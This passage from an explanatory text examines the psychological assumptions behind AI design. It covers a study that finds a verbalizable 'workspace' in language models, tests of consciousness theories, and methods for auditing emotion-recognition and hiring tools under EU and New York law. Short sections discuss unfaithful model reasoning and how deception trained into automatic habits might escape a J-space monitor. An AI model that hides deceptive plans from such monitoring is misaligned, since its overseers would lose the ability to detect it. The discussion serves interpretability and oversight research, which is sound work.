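None of this matters for the Hex program, because its designers could measure whether searching improved the moves, and it did. The theory does harm when a designer relies on properties that nobody has tested. For example, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, but calling that reasoning "System 2" can lead designers to assume that it does, as if the model were consciously following those steps. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point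 to earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A bank that relied on such descriptions to explain why it refused loans could give its customers reasons that played no part in the decision.

### A global workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory also distinguishes automatic from deliberate processing, but it proposes a mechanism. The psychologist Bernard Baars put it forward in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version that describes the mechanism in terms of neurons. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all these processes. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with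 it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models. They tested for five properties drawn from the theory. Information in the workspace should be available for report, respond to instructions, serve as material for reasoning, be usable for many tasks, and make up only a small part of what the model processes.

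A language model passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. To find activations that the model could put into words, the team measured how a small change at one layer affects the last layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, for the same word or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into a score for each word gives a short list of words that the model tends to output. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens and uses the term "J-space" for the set of activations it picks out.

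The words often corresponded to steps the model never wrote down. When it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without showing its working, the lens displayed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing "ant" with "spider" inside the model changed its answer about the number of legs from 6 to 8. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, its answers gave the language as French and the old currency as the franc. But it kept writing in Spanish, which suggests that routine prediction doesn't use the J-space.

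These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing and saw the predicted effect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who contributed to the commentary, replicated the core claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He had already suspected, for engineering reasons unrelated to the brain, that models must store intermediate results somewhere. He thinks the finding matters whether or not the comparison with a global workspace holds.

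The comparison is less secure. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the theory's whole architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences. They say the analogy is weakest in how broadcasting happens. The brain uses loops that send signals back and forth, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. Dehaene and Naccache add that the paper does not fully demonstrate "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Later analyses did find something like it when the model processed ambiguous material.

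Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, also writing in the commentary, accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but they want more evidence that these form a single unified system. The lens may create part of the resemblance. It selects activations that strongly affect the model's later output, so we would expect those activations to have wide effects. It also labels only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. A workspace found this way will look verbal even if the model also reasons with concepts that have no such entry. Theory-laden observation can therefore affect the study of AI systems as well as brains.

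### The test of the theory in people

Global neuronal workspace theory has had mixed results in neuroscience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) tested it against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

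The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, would carry information about what people saw and show a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The rival theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronized for as long as the picture was shown.

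The results contradicted parts of both theories. A program analyzing recordings from electrodes inside the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from the back of the cortex, and about 70% using signals from the prefrontal cortex. But the prefrontal recordings held almost no information about which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see it, and the second burst was generally missing. Activity at the back lasted, as integrated information theory predicted, but the lasting synchronization did not appear. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige argue that poor measurement can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Researchers now plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, following a protocol by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global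 neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The result is only weak evidence against the J-space. Ferrante and colleagues tested where and when the brain carries out these processes, and they acknowledge that a theorist could change the anatomy and keep the computational idea, which is what Gurnee and colleagues borrowed. But the J-space can't confirm the brain theory either. If a language model develops a workspace, that is evidence that a workspace is useful to a system that has to reason in words, and people might still reason differently. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they helped create the theory, so they are not neutral judges of it.

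The theory suggested a new way of training. If a model reasons with things it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted. Removing 63 related words from the J-space undid part of the improvement, raising the model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23. Developers can use this method without resolving any questions about consciousness.

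Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding that a model is honest just because its J-space shows no sign of deception. A harmful habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does, and a plan whose main idea has no single word might not show up clearly in the lens. A safety team might miss these cases if it relied on the theory and assumed that every deliberate plan has to pass through the workspace.

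## How to find and test the assumptions in a design

A team that wants to find the psychological assumptions in a system can work through seven steps:

1. List the claims about people that the design depends on.
2. Trace each claim to the studies behind it.
3. Check who took part in those studies.
4. Test whether the system measures what its makers say it measures.
5. Change one assumption at a time and see whether the decision changes.
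6. Work out who bears the errors.
7. Decide whether to keep, change or drop the design.

Researchers have published methods for most of these steps, though usually for only one or two at a time. Doing the steps in order saves work, because a team that starts with accuracy tests may spend months improving a measure it would have dropped after an afternoon of reading.

### Listing the claims

Designers rarely write down the assumptions they find obvious. Jacobs and Wallach describe an example from outside psychology, the British Universal Credit benefits system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and would then get too little in benefits. The designers had assumed that any one-month window contains one month's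 pay. To find such assumptions, a team can ask what would have to be true of people for each design choice to make sense.

In *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) developed a matrix for applying this kind of questioning to hiring software. It has seven rows, with columns for the information an auditor should collect and for the questions and methods for collecting it. The table below shortens these columns and adds their entries for Humantic AI, one of the two products in the stability audit described earlier.

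| Element | Question | Where to find the answer | Entry for Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring system | What is it called? | Sales material | Humantic |
| Funnel stage | At what stage of hiring does it operate? | Sales material | Screening |
| Goal | What is it for? | Sales material, interviews with developers and hiring managers | Personality |
| Data | What data go into training, testing and running it? | Interviews, the data | CV, LinkedIn profile, Twitter profile |
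| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimize? | Interviews, the models and the product | Matching people to jobs by personality profile |
| Assumption | How do the data relate to what the hiring manager wants? | Interviews | Personality is a good predictor of job fit |
| Epistemological roots | Where does the assumption come from, and what do its critics say? | Archives, interviews, observation at work | Personality types: personality is stable and predicts performance |

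Sloane and colleagues also filled in the matrix for three other products, using public information. Codility, which gives programmers coding exercises, relies on the assumption that test scores predict ability. They traced this assumption to vocational aptitude testing. For Pymetrics, which scores applicants on games, they wrote "eugenics", meaning the idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

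Auditors usually look at a product's goal, data and function. Sloane and colleagues added the assumption behind the product and the roots of that assumption, because a product can do exactly what its makers intended and still be worthless if the intention depends on a false claim. Their example is a program that judges from a video interview whether an applicant is trustworthy. Auditors who only compared its results for men and women would not find out whether trustworthiness shows in a face.

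The funnel stage matters because a product can inherit errors from earlier stages. If a recruiting program shows a job mainly to men, the program that later ranks the CVs can't consider women who didn't apply because they never saw the job. Similarly, the shop's anger detector depends on the program that locates faces in the video.

An auditor can use the row on roots to decide where to look for problems, but a claim with an ugly history may still be true. Cognitive ability tests share much of the history that Sloane and colleagues attribute to Pymetrics, yet they predict job performance better than conscientiousness does. The matrix also has no row for the strength of the evidence, the people researchers tested or the people harmed by mistakes.

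### An assumption register for the shop

An assumption register can record the evidence and the people behind it. It lists the claims that a design borrows, each with its source, its evidence, the people researchers tested it on and the design choice that depends on it. For the hypothetical shop that wants to detect angry customers, it might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Evidence | Tested on | Design choice |
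|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onlookers can sort feelings into seven categories from a face | Basic emotion theory | Moderate to strong agreement when people choose from a short list, weaker when they use their own words | Mostly people in industrialized countries | The label scheme |
| Angry people usually scowl | Basic emotion theory | An average of 13% for the full expressions of six emotions, and at most 35% for any one emotion in an earlier analysis | People in laboratories and at events such as judo matches | Cropping the video to faces, sending alerts |
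| People who aren't angry seldom scowl | Basic emotion theory | Few studies report it | Unknown for shoppers | Sending alerts |
| A customer who stays to talk wanted help | A simple model of rational choice | None, and politeness is another explanation | Nobody | Learning after installation |
| Less visible anger means better service | The designers' intuition | None | Nobody | The training objective |

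Tracing a claim means going back to the original study or to a review that combined several, because later accounts tend to leave out the qualifications, as some did when describing how KTO draws on prospect theory. If the source turns out to be the designers' own intuition, as it is for the objective in the last row, that is still useful to know.

The shop counts a false alarm as 1 and a missed case as 4. These weights are value judgments, so the shop should record them separately, with the name of whoever chose them.

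### Testing the measure

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies them to a measure of gender bias in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies them to language models that judge other systems. For each part, the table gives a possible test of the shop's anger score.

| Part | Question | Test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
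| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Show cashiers some high-scoring clips |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the construct? | Check whether it can register quiet anger or an angry voice |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures? | Compare it with customers' own reports |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Run it on people who are reading small print |
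| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things? | See whether high scorers complain more often |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | See whether scores rise when the card reader fails |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Watch how staff treat the customers it flags |

The anger score would probably pass the test of face validity, since a scowl looks angry, but it would probably have the most trouble with discriminant validity. The shop should also finish the predictive test before staff see any alerts, because if an assistant responds to an alert by approaching a calm customer, and the customer complains about being approached, the complaint would seem to confirm the alert.

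Customers' own reports need checking too. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men were more likely than women to overstate their height, and overstated it by more. Averaging many reports would not remove this kind of error, because it is consistently in one direction and differs between groups. If some groups of customers are more reluctant to admit they were angry, the software will appear to make more false alarms about them than it really does.

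Sloane and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require the auditor to know anyone's true score. A company that sells personality scores assumes that personality is stable, so its scores shouldn't change with the file format of a CV. The stability audit applied this idea without requiring the auditor and vendor to agree on whether personality is stable. But Sloane and colleagues go too far when they extend the test to constructs in general, arguing that all of them are implicitly claimed to be stable. Anger can pass in a minute, so although the shop's software should give the same clip the same score twice, it shouldn't be expected to give a customer the same score on Monday and Thursday.

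### From a test score to a decision

Suppose the supplier reports that its model matches the annotators on 95% of new clips and concludes that the shop should use it. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt a four-step method from the theory of psychological testing to examine such conclusions. The steps are to state exactly what you want to conclude, list the conditions that would make the conclusion valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

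They also divide long arguments into shorter inferences. The supplier's argument contains four:

- Generalization: the model will do equally well on more clips of the same kind. This holds if the test clips are numerous, representative and independent of the model.
- Extrapolation: it will do equally well in other shops, with other cameras and lighting.
- Conceptualization: matching the annotators' labels amounts to detecting anger.
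- Decision: the shop should act on the scores. This requires an alert rule that reflects the costs of errors, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects.

The 95% figure directly supports only the generalization. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison with a bridge, which one failed span can make useless, and advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest span. In the shop's case, the weakest span is conceptualization, and more test clips would not strengthen it.

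Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often they will be wrong. A similar result for emotion software would help the shop choose between two suppliers, but not with the alerts, because those depend on the actual probability that a customer is angry.

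Low scores need to be interpreted just as carefully. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used 15 years of survey data to predict outcomes for American teenagers. The best of 160 models scored only 0.19 for school grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Before concluding that grades are unpredictable, researchers would have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the survey had missed something important. Similarly, if the shop's software failed, it might still be possible to detect anger in a shop, because the designers had thrown away the sound and most of the picture.

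### Changing one assumption at a time

The earlier calculation of how many scowling customers are angry used three figures: 5% of customers are angry, 10% of the others scowl, and 35% of angry customers scowl. The table changes only the third. The costs are for 2,000 customers.

| Angry customers who scowl | Scowling customers who are angry | Cost of flagging every scowl | Cost of flagging no one |
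|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 230 | 400 |
| 35% | 16% | 450 | 400 |
| 13% | 6% | 538 | 400 |

The 90% is the figure a designer would assume by taking the theory's description of an angry face literally, and no study supports that figure. With the shop's threshold of 20%, only the 90% justifies an alert, so the decision depends on a claim that psychologists dispute.

The shop only needs to know whether more or less than 47.5% of angry customers scowl, because the two policies cost the same at that point. It could find out by asking customers at the exit whether they had been angry and having trained coders check the video for scowls. At a base rate of 5%, it would have to question about 2,000 people to find 100 angry ones. If 35 of those had scowled, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 44%, entirely below 47.5%, and the shop could stop there. If 45 had scowled, the interval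 would run from about 35% to 55%, which includes 47.5%, so the shop would need to question more people. Angry customers may also be the least willing to stop for a survey.

The 5% and the 10% are guesses, so the team should vary them too. If 10% of customers are angry instead of 5%, a scowl frequency of 35% gives a 28% chance of anger, which is enough for an alert. With a frequency of 13%, more than 16% of all customers would have to be angry before alerts made sense, and few shops probably have that many angry customers.

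Teams can also vary many choices at once. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts multiverse analysis, in which researchers analyse the same data in every defensible way and report all the results. The team lists the decisions in a design, including those that nobody consciously made, then builds a version for each combination of options and calculates its accuracy and fairness. With three label schemes, two ways to crop the picture, two rules for borderline clips and three thresholds, the shop would have 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions. If one group of customers gets more false alarms in nearly all of them, the cause is unlikely to be any one of these decisions.

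Reporting all 36 versions also prevents "fairness hacking" (the paper's term), in which a supplier reports only the version with the most flattering score. But agreement among the versions is weak evidence that they are right if they all make the same mistake, such as assuming that faces reveal anger.

A designer can similarly test a system that infers what people want by repeating the inference with several models of human choice. In the experiments described earlier, small errors in the model usually did little damage, but exceptions are possible in theory, so the designer has to check. In the toaster example, adding the customer's impatience to the model reversed the ranking of the two toasters.

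### Which findings deserve a new study

Nobody can replicate every finding that designers borrow. In 2017, Sarma and colleagues proposed concentrating on "linchpin" findings, which many other claims depend on, because confirming one would raise confidence in a whole body of research. They wanted a coordinated effort to replicate the findings behind theories of human values, so that AI designers could rely on them.

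Under the proposal, researchers would nominate studies and topics on an open, wiki-style site, and experts would debate the nominations until they agreed on how to proceed. The debate could be informal or follow the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed. In a Delphi exercise, experts typically answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Teams would then register their plans before trying to replicate the findings that were precise enough to test.

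Sarma and colleagues recognized that replication suits only some questions. For broader disagreements, which they call linchpin controversies, they suggested workshops, special issues of journals and quick rounds of discussion among experts. They proposed starting with the dispute over whether emotions are innate programs or largely constructed. Their other candidates were research on what experienced meditators say about their own emotions, and models in which infants' long dependence on others shapes how they come to understand themselves. They left open who would run the project, but cited the Center for Open Science as evidence that modest resources would be enough.

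A year later they were still calling for such an effort. Other researchers have since done parts of the work for their own reasons. SCORE tested claims from across the social and behavioural sciences, and another large team repeated the central experiments of prospect theory. The closest thing to the expert debate on emotion is probably the 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, who started from different theories. The most distinctive part of the proposal was to choose studies based on which findings AI designers rely on, and none of these projects did that.

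The shop's figures show how a designer could make that choice. A claim is worth testing if the answer is uncertain and could change the decision. Suppose the designers consider scowl frequencies of 90%, 35% and 13% equally likely. Flagging no one then costs slightly less on average, at 400 compared with 406. If they knew the true frequency, they would flag scowls only if it were 90%, which would save 170. Because they give that a one-in-three chance, knowing the frequency is worth about 57 for every 2,000 customers. If they have read the published studies and think 90% has only a 5% chance of being right, knowing it is worth 8.5. The shop might then reasonably skip the survey and drop the alerts.

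### Disputes that more data can't settle

Opposing experts who would each run a different experiment can agree on one together. Researchers call this adversarial collaboration, and the test of two theories of consciousness described earlier is an example. A basic emotion theorist and a critic could do the same for the shop. They would first have to agree on what counts as a scowl and who counts as angry.

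The second question is hard because both sides could accept every measurement and still disagree about which definition of anger to use. Suppose mild annoyance counts as anger. The base rate might rise from 5% to 15%, while the share of angry people who scowl falls to 20%. Someone who scowls would then have a 26% chance of being angry, which is above the shop's 20% threshold for an alert. But overlooking a mildly annoyed person does less harm than overlooking a furious one. If a missed case counts as 2 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 33% and the alert is no longer worthwhile.

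Jacobs and Wallach distinguish debates about how to measure an agreed idea from debates about which idea to measure. They regard the second kind as debates about values. If two managers want shorter queues but disagree about whether to time them with a camera or from the till records, a test can show which method is more accurate. If they disagree about whether good service means short queues or patient staff, no test will settle it. Jacobs and Wallach object to hiding such disagreements inside mathematics, where the people a system affects are least able to take part.

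Replication can't settle every question about what people want either. In the toaster example, someone had to decide whether to treat the customer's impatience as a mistake. The register should record such decisions explicitly.

### Who bears the errors, and what the shop should do

The totals in the table of costs don't show which customers are affected most. If the shop flags every scowl, 190 of its 1,900 calm customers get an unwanted visit from an assistant. Suppose a tenth of the calm customers have low, heavy eyebrows or poor eyesight, and appear to scowl 40% of the time. They account for 76 of the false alarms, and the other 1,710 calm customers account for 114. This tenth therefore gets 40% of the false alarms, and assistants will approach the same people on many of their trips to the shop.

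Customers who keep getting stopped could explain how it feels and whether an offer of help seems kind or threatening. Cashiers could say whether they want a warning at all. Sloane and colleagues want researchers to study how applicants experience hiring software, and to work with unions and other worker organizations on less invasive tools. The designers chose the costs of 1 and 4 without asking anyone who would bear them. Talking to a few people can correct those costs, though it can't establish how often angry customers scowl.

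It might also produce a better design. The shop should not send alerts for scowls, given the published figures. It could instead give cashiers a button to call for help, and send an assistant whenever a card reader rejects the same card twice or a queue gets too long. These measures respond to things the shop can observe directly, so they don't depend on a theory about what anger looks like.

### What the law requires designers to write down

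The EU's AI Act will require companies to document some of their assumptions. It treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk. One example on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page closely resembles the shop. Cameras screen the mood of a concert audience, and security staff go wherever it is getting aggressive. The amended text of the act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines emotion recognition to include inferring people's intentions from biometric data, so a supplier couldn't avoid the rules by claiming to detect who is about to shout instead of who is angry.

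Article 10 sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems. Paragraph 2(d), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires a provider's practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions", especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. For the shop's supplier, one such assumption would be that an annotator's click on "angry" represents anger. Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system.

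Providers must also prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation describes the main design choices and the rationale and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system is meant to be used. It also covers the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimize, labelling procedures, accuracy for specific groups, and why the performance metrics are appropriate.

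This is close to an assumption register, but it lacks the column for evidence. A supplier could write that it assumes faces reveal emotions, and neither provision expressly requires it to cite a study showing that they do. The documentation is meant for regulators, so customers may never see it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include emotion recognition and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are still a draft, with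 the final version due by August 2027.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to audit the results of automated hiring and promotion tools, not the assumptions behind them. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool selects 30 of 200 women and 50 of 250 men, the rates are 15% and 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

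The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. The random scores in the earlier example would tend to give ratios close to 1. When the law was still a bill, Sloane and colleagues warned that it didn't specify what an audit should contain and could become "a bureaucratic shield for unscrupulous companies". The final rules specify how to calculate the ratios, but they leave out the questions about assumptions that Sloane and colleagues wanted auditors to ask.

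### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors can inspect the data and models and can raise problems while a design is still easy to change. But they work for a company that wants to sell the product, so it is harder for them to report that its central idea is wrong. Outsiders can say so more freely but often see less of the system. Sloane and colleagues note that employers don't have to tell applicants which hiring systems they use, so outsiders may have to piece together the facts from advertisements and trademark filings.

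Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares two audits that hiring-software companies paid for. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which examined the documents for one assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but didn't analyse the data or models. HireVue then put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement and misrepresented it in a press release. Pymetrics gave researchers from Northeastern University access to its data and source code. The researchers examined seven models, received their funding before they delivered the results, and kept the right to publish.

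Brookings attributes some of the difference to money, since an auditing firm depends on its clients and academics have other income. Two cases are too few to show that this was the cause, but the incentive is clear. Both audits also focused on discrimination, so an employer couldn't learn from even the better one whether Pymetrics' games measure anything that matters at work.

An auditor who shares the designers' theory can miss its flaws, even with full access and independence. A psychologist who accepts basic emotion theory might check the shop's labels carefully, find that the annotators agree, and approve them. Sloane and colleagues therefore want audit teams to include social scientists, psychologists and historians of science as well as lawyers and data scientists. Mixing professions isn't quite enough, because all the members may have learned the same theory. For each important claim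 in the register, the team should consult someone who has argued against it in print.

Such audits also cost money. Brookings points out that skilled engineers who work on fairness aren't building features a company can sell. The reading behind a register is fairly cheap and only has to be done once per theory, so suppliers that use the same seven emotion labels could share it. Tests on the system's own users cost more, as the shop's 2,000 interviews suggest.

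### Whether audits change designs

There is little evidence that auditing assumptions improves products. Sloane and colleagues describe their matrix as a proposal and call for research on whether using it reduces harm.

Some companies have changed or withdrawn products after finding a problem. Amazon abandoned its biased recruiting program without telling the public, and a Reuters reporter uncovered the story a few years later, but that bias didn't come from a psychological theory. Microsoft's withdrawal of its emotion recognition feature is more relevant, because the company cited doubts about the science. HireVue in effect tested an assumption by leaving it out. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, and said its own research had found that their words were more useful for predicting performance.

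The companies made all three decisions internally, and outsiders can't tell how much the evidence counted compared with bad publicity or the fear of lawsuits. A company with many design teams could run a better test by randomly choosing half of them to complete an assumption register before building. It could then compare how many designs each half changed or dropped, and how well the finished systems' conclusions about people matched those people's own reports.
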